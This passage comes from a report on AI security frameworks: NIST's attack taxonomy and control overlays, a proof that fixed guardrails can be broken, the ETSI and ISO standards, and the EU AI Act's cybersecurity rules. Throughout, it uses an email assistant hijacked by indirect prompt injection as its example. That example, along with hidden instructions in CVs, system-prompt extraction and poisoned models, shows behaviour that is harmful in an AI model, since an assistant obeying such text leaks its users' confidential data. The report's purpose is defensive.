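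The numbering in the 2025 edition is inconsistent, so precise references would help. The text uses NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017 for attacks on availability, but neither number appears in the index at the front. In June 2025, NIST also posted a notice on its site for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) about an error on the page where that index begins. Readers could also confuse NIST's numbers with those in MITRE ATLAS, which begin with "AML". A company that tests its assistant against a hostile email can now label the attack with NIST's number, MITRE's number or either of two OWASP names.

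### From attacks to controls

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, and a companion document groups them into baselines for systems of different importance. A *control overlay* adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system. It can add controls, set values that the catalogue leaves open, or explain what a general control means for that kind of system.

NIST (2026) described its method for AI overlays in an annotated outline for a workshop in January. NIST starts with the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy and finds the SP 800-53 controls that counter them. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have and tailors the selection to a particular use. This improves on a list of attacks because it links each control to the attacks it counters.

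The outline covers only predictive AI, so NIST has not yet shown how it would adapt a control for an LLM. The right-hand column below is an invented adaptation of one control, AC-06 (least privilege), which limits every person and program to the access they need.

| Part of the entry | NIST's outline for predictive AI | Invented version for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the moderate baseline? | Yes | Yes |
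| Life-cycle phase | Continuous | Continuous |
| Assumption | AI access control may be part of the organisation's existing system | The company already limits which files each employee can open |
| Guidance | Give users, services, models and pipelines the minimum access they need, and consider separate identities for training, running and monitoring the model | Search files with the employee's own permissions, and require approval to send mail when a stranger's message is in the prompt |
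| Related attacks | Model poisoning and data poisoning | Indirect prompt injection and theft from connected resources |

An administrator can usually decide in advance what access an ordinary program needs. But the access that is safe for the email assistant depends on what is in the prompt, so the overlay has to specify when the assistant loses a permission as well as which permissions it has.

SI-03(08), the control on unauthorised commands, also shows why a company shouldn't apply the predictive AI outline to an LLM unchanged. NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. That may work for a model that reads numbers from machine sensors, but it is much less useful for an LLM, which can treat an ordinary sentence in an email as a command.

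The outline also includes threat modelling, as control SA-11(02), which is not in the moderate baseline. Developers should keep their understanding of threats up to date from development to deployment and track weaknesses in the model, data and tools. NIST doesn't specify a method, so one supplier could use STRIDE and another MAESTRO. NIST also assumes that the methods are consistent whether an organisation builds the system or buys it. This is doubtful for LLM products, given how differently Anthropic, Google and GitHub treated the same attack on their coding agents.

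NIST worked out 11 controls in the outline and named 48 more that it might include. It added explanation to all 11 and, in one, also proposed when to scan for vulnerabilities, but it did not change any of the underlying requirements. At least in this early form, the overlay is closer to advice on applying existing rules than to a new set of rules for AI.

NIST also assumes that organisations using the overlay already have a cybersecurity programme, a process for managing risk, and the controls in the moderate baseline. A government department may well have all three, but a small company with one email assistant probably doesn't. NIST asked reviewers to suggest other starting points and said it would revisit the assumption about the baseline.

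### Five planned volumes

In January, NIST planned an introductory volume and four overlays, with drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of the US government's 2026 fiscal year. That quarter ended on 30 June. The table compares the plan with what NIST had published on the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as of its 20 October update.

| Volume | Subject | Planned draft | Published by 20 October 2026 |
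|---|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | By 30 June 2026 | January outline only |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | By 30 June 2026 | January outline only |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Later in 2026 or in 2027 | No draft |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Later in 2026 or in 2027 | No draft |
| IR 8605D | Using single agents and groups of agents | Later in 2026 or in 2027 | No draft |

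NIST was therefore almost four months late with the first two drafts. The volume on generative AI, which the company needs most, and the volume on agents were still only proposed use cases on the project page. NIST planned to finish all five volumes in 2027, "pending available resources". That date looks optimistic, since the remaining volumes cover newer technology than the late drafts do.

NIST may also have to redo some of its work. The January outline links controls to the numbers that the 2025 taxonomy assigns to attacks, while the November draft has a new index for agents. If NIST finalises that index, it will presumably want to use it in IR 8605D.

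The Cyber AI Profile is a separate project that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework describes results, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, and lets organisations choose how to achieve them. NIST published a preliminary draft of the profile in December 2025. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST held its second workshop on the profile on 14 January 2026, where it also presented the overlay outline. At that point, NIST still had to publish a full public draft before it could issue a final version.

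For the email assistant, the profile could help a manager decide that the company must be able to detect a hijacked assistant. An overlay would then suggest controls, such as monitoring the send-mail tool. The company would still need its own threat modelling to find the flaw that lets a stranger become a "known contact" by asking about opening hours.

### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

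While NIST was trying to establish a common language, an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title within a day, and on 20 October NIST renamed the overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS. The federal bodies behind the October incident guidance now include NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.

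The order changes the words but not the attacks or the systems, so a reader who knows about it can usually translate. But researchers already use "superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than people, whereas NIST's project page now includes "predictive SI", a category that covers software for forecasting when a machine will need maintenance. Someone who finds the phrase in a procurement document could easily misunderstand which systems it covers.

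The abbreviation causes a more practical problem in the overlays. In SP 800-53, "SI" has long stood for the system and information integrity family of controls, which includes SI-04 (system monitoring) and SI-10 (input validation). An engineer who asks a supplier for its "SI controls" might now mean either that family or every control on an AI system.

Searching has become harder too. NIST left its older documents unchanged, so the 2025 taxonomy uses "AI" and the 2026 draft uses "SI". The web page for the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), still lists "artificial intelligence" as a keyword, which should help some readers find it. Many people outside the government have kept the old term. Townsend's SecurityWeek article on the October guidance, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026), uses "AI agents" where the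 agencies wrote "SI agents". Anyone who compares frameworks will need to search for both terms, at least for the next few years.

### A proof about fixed guardrails

Some cryptographic methods can be proved secure under stated conditions. The 2025 taxonomy notes that widely used machine-learning methods have no comparable proofs, so people adopt most defences because they seem to work. Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, has since proved a limit on what such defences can achieve. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the result in May 2026 as *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and NIST announced it on 9 June.

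The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) depends on its definitions of alignment and security. Vassilev calls a system aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks undesirable ones, and secure if it withstands attacks that try to force it out of this behaviour. An email assistant that refused every prompt would let no attack through, but it would not be aligned because it would also refuse acceptable prompts. *Guardrails* are the safeguards that enforce aligned behaviour, and they can sit in any layer of the system.

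Vassilev builds on Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. It concerns the complexity K(s) of a string of symbols s, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a typical random string needs a program about as long as the string itself.

Suppose a checker is a program that proves statements about complexity and never proves a false one. Chaitin's argument shows that it must miss some true statements:

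1. Choose a large number L, and write a program that goes through the checker's proofs until it finds one that K(s) > L for some string s. The program then prints s.
2. This program has to contain the checker, which takes some fixed number of bits c, and the number L, which takes about log₂ L bits. Its length is therefore roughly c + log₂ L.
3. If L is large enough, c + log₂ L is less than L. For a checker of 1,000,000 bits and L = 1,000,100, the program needs only about 1,000,020 bits.
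4. The program would then print a string that, according to the checker, no program of L bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never find such a proof.

But some strings must have K(s) > L, because there are 2^(L+1) strings of L + 1 bits and fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of L bits or fewer. The checker therefore misses some true statements, and a larger checker only raises the limit.

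Vassilev extends this reasoning to AI, treating guardrails as the checker. As NIST summarises the result, no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust against attackers who adapt their prompts. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), which cites Vassilev, finds a related limit on verifying that AI is safe, one that faster computers would not remove. It traces this limit to a mismatch between how much a formal system can describe and how much information a single case can contain.

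The proof applies to any fixed set of guardrails, so it still applies each time the company adds a rule in response to a successful attack. NIST therefore wants organisations to give up "one and done" security, in which they test a system once and then rely on it. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes Vassilev's alternative, in which red teams keep looking for new hostile prompts, developers update the guardrails against each one, and operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

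The proof supports these three parts to different degrees. It gives a strong reason to prepare for successful attacks, since it rules out perfect guardrails. The case for constant testing and updating also assumes that blocking known attacks makes new ones harder to find. This is plausible, because many attackers reuse prompts that others have published. But the proof guarantees only that a successful prompt exists, and an attacker might need five minutes or several years to find it.

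A successful prompt does not always lead to harm, either. Under Vassilev's definitions, guardrails fail as soon as an undesirable prompt gets through, even if the assistant cannot act on it. If the company removes the send-mail tool, no email can make the assistant forward invoices through it. The proof therefore supports restricting what the assistant can do more than it supports buying another filter.

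The company can't update its provider's model, but it can follow much of this advice. It could keep a collection of hostile emails, add new tricks as researchers publish them, and rerun them all whenever the provider announces a new version. Since providers also make unannounced changes, it could sensibly repeat the test about once a month. The company also needs an alarm for unusual outgoing mail and an employee authorised to switch off the send-mail tool immediately.

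## ETSI and ISO: two formal standards for AI security

A company can easily ignore advice to rerun its tests every month or to put someone in charge of switching off a tool. Its customers can more easily insist on such measures once a recognised standards body has written them down. Two formal standards for AI security now exist. ETSI, one of three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises, adopted EN 304 223, which consists mainly of requirements, on 8 December 2025. The international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, which offers guidance, in October 2026.

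### From a British code to a European standard

EN 304 223 began as British government policy. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA published guidelines for secure AI development. In May 2024 the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* presented a draft code of practice based on those guidelines. The science and technology department, DSIT, revised the draft and published it in January 2025 as the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025, and national standards bodies then voted to make it a European standard.

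DSIT received 123 responses to its draft. Some respondents saw no need for a new standard, and others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. According to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), the department chose ETSI because industry plays a key role in it, its standards are free and its process is usually fast.

The standard has 13 principles in five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. ETSI (2025) counted 72 separately trackable items in the April specification. Several would help the company with the email assistant, whatever its threat model. The company would have to limit the assistant's permissions on other systems to those it needs, log what the assistant and its users do, and back up any human approval step with technical measures that make it effective.

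The wording on threats became looser between the May 2024 draft and the final code. Principle 3 of the draft, "Model the threats to your system", required developers and operators to model threats, and developers to write down attackers' motives and the routes they might take. In the final code, the basic duty is to "analyse threats", and DSIT moved the written list to its implementation guide so that the code would not be "too prescriptive". The department also declined to add more detailed provisions, partly because a "majority" of respondents had found the existing detail sufficient. In fact, 45% of the 107 who answered that question found it sufficient, while 32% wanted more and 23% didn't know.

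ETSI then kept DSIT's final version of Principle 3 almost word for word, so the consultation on the British draft shaped the European rule on threat modelling more than the European vote did.

### What Principle 3 requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as other standards do. Principle 3 contains both.

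| Provision | Who must act | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers and operators | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Review threat models regularly and cover attacks specific to AI |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Not named | Carry out threat modelling when someone adds or changes a setting | |
| 5.1.3-1.2 | Developers | Manage the risks of functions that the system doesn't need | |
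| 5.1.3-1.3 | Operators | Apply controls, taking account of cost and their tolerance for risk | |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers, then operators | Pass on threats that the developer can't resolve | Describe the risks, their possible impact and what to do about them |
| 5.1.3-3 | Operators | | Get assurance that outside parties can handle the risks they are responsible for |
| 5.1.3-4 | Developers and operators | | Keep monitoring and reviewing the infrastructure |

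A developer is anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, and a system operator is anyone who deploys or maintains one. The company that wrote its own email assistant around a rented model is both, and the model provider is a developer. If the company had bought the assistant ready-made, it would probably be only an operator.

The duty to pass on unresolved threats is the most valuable part of the principle. It addresses the problem behind the forwarded invoices, where each organisation had left the hostile email for another to deal with. Under 5.1.3-2, developers who can't eliminate prompt injection have to tell operators, so that operators can include it in their own threat models. This only works if the developer follows the standard. ETSI requires operators to carry out due diligence on outside providers, but only recommends making sure that those providers conform to the standard.

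The requirement to repeat threat modelling is also useful when the company adds a setting. The "known contact" rule is a new setting, so the company has to review the threats again when it introduces the flaw. But the model provider can update the model without changing any of the company's settings. For major updates, ETSI only recommends that developers test the system as if it were a new version. It also recommends "regular" reviews of threat models without giving an interval.

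ETSI defines threat modelling as identifying and addressing threats to a system "during its design and development phases", which is narrower than its own provisions. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires it at any stage of the life cycle, and 5.1.3-2 expects it of operators, who may have had no part in the design. The sensible reading is that the specific provisions prevail, although a company that wanted to do less could quote the definition. Oddly, the standard first requires threat modelling by name when a setting changes, so an assessor might have to accept a short list of concerns as the initial analysis.

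Principle 3 gives three examples of attacks specific to AI: data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in that data). All three concern training data, which a company that rents its model can do very little about. Such a company's main problem is indirect prompt injection, which the standard mentions in its introduction but not in Principle 3. Because the three attacks are only examples, a competent team would add indirect prompt injection, but the teams that most need a standard might not.

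ETSI's standard prescribes no method. Standards usually list normative references, which are documents a user must follow to conform, but ETSI's entry reads "Not applicable". MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and NIST's taxonomy are among its 25 informative references, which users are free to ignore. The list cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which NIST had already replaced when ETSI adopted the standard.

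### The guide and the assessment document

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a companion report numbered TR 104 128, gives advice on method. It also began in Britain, where DSIT commissioned the original from John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, according to the department's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). The guide works through each provision for four kinds of organisation, and its examples are optional.

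The guide recommends different catalogues of threats for different systems. An organisation that builds a chatbot on a rented model should use OWASP's Top 10, and a company that offers its own LLM to developers should use both ATT&CK and ATLAS. A small team working on an openly available model can choose between ATLAS and the AI Exchange. For the analysis itself, the guide suggests a template in a "standard notation" such as STRIDE or PASTA. PASTA is a longer method that works from business objectives towards simulated attacks. STRIDE isn't a notation, so this advice could leave a beginner unsure what to draw.

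The guide's advice on agents is much better. It suggests listing every system the agent can reach, with its permissions, and asking a security specialist what harm they could do with the same access. For the email assistant, the list would include searching the company's files and sending mail to anyone. Even a specialist who had never heard of prompt injection would see almost immediately that this access is enough to steal a contract. The guide also recommends checking what happens if the agent uses its connections in the wrong order, which might have exposed the "known contact" flaw.

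The example of setting priorities in ETSI's guide is riskier to follow. The guide rates indirect prompt injection as high for a chatbot that helps with recruitment and low for one that summarises internal documents. The low rating is reasonable if only trusted employees write the documents. But if the company's staff see the email assistant mainly as a way to summarise files, they could copy the low rating and forget that strangers can send email to it.

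A further document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess conformance. According to WiredGov, it was still in development in January 2026. How it treats the duty to analyse threats matters a great deal, because an assessor could ask only for a dated threat model with the right headings, or could send the assistant a hostile email and ask where the threat model covers the result.

Writing for DSIT, Hall says in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that the standard contains "clear, testable requirements". Some requirements do fit that description. For example, ETSI requires companies to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and anyone can check whether a company has done so. Testing whether a company has analysed threats is much harder, because the standard doesn't define an adequate analysis.

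Other ETSI work may not settle this. ETSI (2026) has published a separate specification, TS 104 008, for assessing AI systems continuously, arguing that one-off audits no longer suffice for systems that keep changing. More frequent checks would help catch an outdated threat model, but not one that was poor from the start. In its announcement of the standard, ETSI (2026) also promised a more prescriptive report on generative AI. The report's planned topics include deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, but not agents' use of tools.

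### Two companies, one assistant

Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, run identical copies of the email assistant and both set out to follow EN 304 223.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Method and source of threats | STRIDE with OWASP's Top 10 | PASTA with ATLAS |
| The inbox | Inside the company's trust boundary | Untrusted, because anyone can write to it |
| Indirect prompt injection | Low: the assistant mostly summarises internal files | High: the assistant can send those files out |
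| Known contacts | Safe | Possibly attackers |
| Attachments | No approval needed for known contacts | An employee approves each one |

Both companies have analysed threats using methods and sources that ETSI's guide recommends, and both have applied controls in line with their costs and risk tolerance, as 5.1.3-1.3 requires. Both could therefore plausibly conform, even though their threat models contradict each other. A crosswalk could translate Alder's OWASP names into Birch's ATLAS names, but the companies would still disagree about whether a stranger can become a known contact, a factual question that Alder has got wrong.

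ETSI also requires developers and operators to make sure their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and to grant only the permissions a system needs. A strict assessor could still fail Alder on either requirement. But no LLM system withstands every attack, and ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after an organisation has applied its controls. The assessor therefore has to decide which attacks the assistant should withstand, and would naturally look to Alder's threat model, where the attack is rated low.

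Some of these differences are justified. If Birch holds medical records and Alder only price lists, Birch should be stricter. But an outsider who reads the two threat models may not be able to tell a difference in risk tolerance from a mistake. The written list of motives and attack routes in the British draft would have helped, because anyone comparing the two companies' lists would have noticed that Alder's had no route through the inbox. The final standard still requires an organisation to document security risks and planned safeguards when it decides whether to create a system, but not which attackers it has assumed. ETSI could have kept the list and still let each company choose its own method.

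### ISO/IEC 27090

The ISO standard, by contrast, is guidance, so a company can use it to improve a threat model but has no requirements to conform to. According to the Serbian standards body's record, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (ISS, 2026), the standard was published on 14 October and aims to help organisations of any size understand, detect and mitigate threats specific to AI systems.

According to the commentary *ISO/IEC 27090* on ISO27001security, a website about ISO's security standards, the standard's main text first explains how general information security applies to AI, then describes how attackers can compromise an AI system, and ends with mitigations. It covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion (misleading a model with crafted input), membership inference, model inversion, model theft, prompt injection and output injection. Each gets about a page on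 what the attack is, its possible effects, and how to detect and mitigate it.

The part on mitigations also considers how they interact with threats and with one another, which teams easily overlook. For example, if the company logs every message the assistant handles, it can investigate a theft more easily, but it also creates a second copy of its confidential mail that could be stolen.

Annex A maps attacks to the stages of a system's life cycle and to the assets they affect. The academic models from Tartu and from Batzolis and colleagues each concentrate on either stages or assets. With a combined mapping, the company could start from an asset, such as the old mail it uses for fine-tuning, and see that poisoning threatens it before training, while inference attacks threaten it afterwards. The company would first have to identify its assets, since it wouldn't look up the assistant's saved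 notes if it hadn't recognised them as one. Two further annexes cover AI versions of conventional attacks and federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. None of the main clauses or annexes is devoted to agents.

ISO27001security criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries. It argues that the standard largely disregards insider threats and accidents, such as design flaws and bugs, and that it considers harm to the system's owner but not to users or third parties.

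The criticism is stronger for accidents than for insiders. A dishonest employee who poisons the fine-tuning data uses much the same technique as an outsider, so most of the advice on poisoning still applies. But if a misread price leads the assistant to accept a bad order, there is no attacker, and ordinary security standards won't cover the failure either. EN 304 223 does slightly better because it requires systems to cope with unexpected inputs and failure of the AI system.

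ISO's drafters may originally have intended a broader scope. Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090*, a record of the 2024 draft, describes guidance on "security threats and failures". The published version replaces "failures" with "compromises", which suggests an attacker. The German title of the final draft still used the German word for "failures" in June 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026).

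### Four years of drafting

ISO began work on 27090 in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Comments on the committee draft closed in March 2024, eight months before Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol. DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) dates the next draft to April 2025, two months before Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak. The standard had reached its final draft by February 2026, according to ISO27001security's *AI security standard at FDIS*, and was published eight months later. By contrast, MITRE published its OpenClaw investigation about two weeks after the first attack it covered.

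Critics who think formal standards are too slow for AI can point to this record. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* says an ISO standard usually takes more than three years, in a field where risks and controls change daily. The delay matters most for agents, because companies began giving models tools and memory on a large scale when the text was already in its formal stages. It matters less for poisoning and prompt injection, which work much as they did in 2024.

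Formal standards can take less than four years. EN 304 223 went from a British draft to a European standard in 19 months. ETSI had a head start because the UK government had already written and consulted on the text. The text also left out method, which practitioners disagree about most, and that probably helped. Organisations that can skip international votes don't always move faster, as the delays to NIST's overlays show.

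A standards body can also separate material that changes slowly from material that changes fast. The duty to tell a customer about an unresolved threat should still make sense in ten years, whereas a list of attacks may need revising every few months. ETSI roughly does this by putting duties in the standard and examples in the guide, but it needs to keep the guide current. The guide's May 2025 version refers readers to supply-chain risk as the third entry in OWASP's list, but it has been the fourth since August 2026. The British code also needs to be kept current. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that the code would soon change to match ETSI's standard, but DSIT's page for the code lists no update since January 2025.

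Defenders of the slow process reply that consensus gives a standard authority. ISO27001security, despite its complaints, argues that the best standards stabilise markets and win wide acceptance, and that ISO improves them over time. It is too early to know whether 27090 will be one of the best, because it was published less than two months ago.

ETSI's standard already carries authority, and IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* attributes the standard's wider standing to the vote by national standards organisations. Those organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. An OWASP list could not require this of them. A buyer in Estonia and a supplier in Portugal can now put the same document in a contract. A small company can download it for free, whereas DIN's price for the final draft of the ISO standard started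 at €233.60.

However, consensus can only lend authority to what people have agreed on. In ETSI's case, that includes the duties to analyse threats, repeat the analysis when settings change and warn the next organisation in the chain, but not how to do the analysis. Birch therefore could not tell from a contract that cites EN 304 223 whether Alder had thought about its inbox. A company that follows the standard also does not gain the presumption of legal compliance that comes with a harmonised standard, since EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the record of the Estonian edition, links EN 304 223 to no EU directive or regulation.

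## The EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement and the standard meant to specify it

For AI systems, the presumption of legal compliance would come from the AI Act, an EU regulation published in July 2024 that sets stricter rules for riskier systems. Article 15 requires cybersecurity for systems the Act classes as high-risk. European standards bodies are still drafting prEN 18282, the standard that will specify this requirement. The EU has postponed the requirement, partly because such standards weren't ready.

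### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

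The email assistant meets neither condition. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component. So if a stranger's email made the assistant forward every invoice the company holds, that would not breach Article 15. Data protection law would still require the company to secure personal data in its mail.

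If the personnel department asks the assistant to rank job applications that arrive in the same inbox, the assistant probably becomes high-risk because this is an employment use. Article 15 would then cover attacks by applicants who hide instructions in a CV. The distinction makes sense given the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. But the model, the inbox and the flaw are the same, so an analyst tracing attacks would draw nearly the same diagram in both cases. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the coding agents that leaked keys to Aonan Guan and the customer service agent that Zenity attacked would also normally fall outside Article 15.

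The new use also changes who is responsible. Under Article 25, a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. This duty is a legal counterpart to ETSI's rule that developers must pass on threats they can't resolve. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which takes one sentence in a contract. The company might still get some of the information through a written agreement with whoever supplies the model, which a separate rule requires.

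### What "appropriate" leaves open

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Providers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these, and their solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

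The article doesn't specify which attackers to assume or how often an attack may succeed. It does require providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. A buyer could therefore learn how accurately the assistant ranks applicants, but not how often a hostile CV manipulates the ranking.

The article also does not mention prompt injection. Hidden words in a CV are arguably inputs designed to make the model err, and the general duty to withstand unauthorised third parties should cover them anyway. It is less clear whether that duty covers an employee who manipulates the assistant through a valid account, since an employee is hardly an unauthorised third party. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and the Act's separate rule for general-purpose models.

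Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an independent assessment body. The company would therefore decide for itself, before the system goes into use, whether its protection against hostile CVs was appropriate, though a regulator could later question that decision.

### A different duty for the most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this category. Providers of these models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. In its safety and security chapter, providers commit to a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to keep out, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. They then choose safeguards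 to match, such as protection for unreleased model weights.

Neither Article 15 nor ETSI's final Principle 3 requires anyone to name the attackers. The code's security measures mainly protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. A provider could guard its weights perfectly and still serve a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email. Article 55 also requires providers to test their models against attacks and reduce systemic risks, but the theft of one company's invoices is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. So neither Article 15 nor Article 55 covers the hostile email to the company's assistant.

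The code also has detailed rules on responsibility, but only within a provider's organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It includes a legal analysis and a checklist because providers needed clarification. Neither the roles nor the checklist would settle whether the model provider, the platform or the customer should stop a hostile email.

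### How a harmonised standard makes a duty testable

Article 15 is vague partly by design. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Ombudsman explains. The Commission asks recognised standards organisations, usually CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act, to produce a standard. Their experts draft it, national standards bodies comment and vote, and the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Providers can choose another method, but have to show that it is good enough.

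A hypothetical standard might require the company to hide instructions in 300 CVs, and pass the assistant only if none of the instructions changed an applicant's ranking. If such attacks succeeded 1% of the time, independently of one another, the assistant would have only about a 5% chance of passing (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A pass would therefore be fair evidence that these attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. It would be much weaker evidence about new kinds of attack, but two assessors could run the same test and agree on the result.

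### What prEN 18282 contains

CEN and CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) is meant to specify the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, though other organisations can use it too. It covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves others, such as stolen passwords and badly configured servers, to other standards. CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard is adequate, which ETSI's standard lacks.

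The draft's main clauses closely follow the four questions of threat modelling, though its headings don't use the term "threat model". A provider establishes the system's circumstances and assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, determines the risks and selects measures, then tests the result. A further clause covers documenting each part. The list of AI-specific assets is in a normative annex, so it is part of the requirements. This could help a company that might otherwise forget to list the assistant's saved notes.

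The form of the analysis is much less settled. Like ETSI's standard, the draft has no normative references, so a provider can choose any method. None of its headings mentions a system diagram or trust boundaries, the parts that the first analysis of the email assistant got wrong. One heading in the clause on testing covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, but no heading covers attackers' motives or their routes into the system.

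The clause on measures follows the list in Article 15. The table applies it to an assistant that ranks job applicants.

| Subject | Example | Pages of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone plants false examples in the hiring records that the company uses for fine-tuning | 24–26 |
| Model poisoning | The rented model contains a hidden trigger | 26–28 |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | An applicant words a CV so that the assistant overrates it | 29–31 |
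| Confidentiality attacks | An applicant gets the assistant to reveal its ranking instructions | 31–33 |
| Model flaws | The model can't reliably separate a CV's text from the company's instructions | 34–35 |
| Generative AI, including LLMs | An applicant hides an instruction in a CV | 35–36 |

The first five subjects come from the Act, and the draft divides each into preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. The drafters added the sixth, which has no such divisions and takes up about a page. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and its list of attacks fits classifiers better than it fits agents that read email. Following the list closely makes the standard easy to check against the law, but leaves little space for the attack that matters most for many LLM systems.

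They do at least define indirect prompt injection, but some of their other definitions differ from those used elsewhere. They count the theft of a system prompt as a confidentiality attack, whereas Microsoft's severity rules exclude such leaks. They also extend data poisoning to data a system retrieves while running. A false document planted in the company's files would therefore be data poisoning under their definition, but a weakness in document search on OWASP's list.

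If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft also lets a provider use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible for a problem like prompt injection, but a company like Alder could confidently justify a mistaken threat model, much as it could under ETSI's standard.

### Why the EU moved the deadline

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated this October. The Digital Omnibus then changed the dates when the rules for high-risk systems apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have applied.

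| Duty | Original date | Date now in force | Source of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | prEN 18282, still a draft |
| Article 15, for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | prEN 18282, still a draft |
| Article 55, for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | Unchanged | Code of practice |

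In the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council give the late standards as one reason for the delay, alongside late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Late standards can't be the whole explanation, because Article 55 took effect without any. As of October, the Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models. Providers of those models rely on the code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. A similar code might have worked for high-risk systems, but those have far more providers, many of them small companies that would struggle to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means.

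prEN 18282 may be ready in time for the new date. iTeh's catalogue entry *prEN 18282* shows that the draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date for that stage, and gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. The consultation in Germany closed on 15 July, according to DIN. The first standard for the Act, on quality management, offers a rough guide to what comes next. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July, and the Commission cited it in October. A similar gap would put prEN 18282 in the Official Journal around April 2027, leaving providers seven or eight months to apply it.

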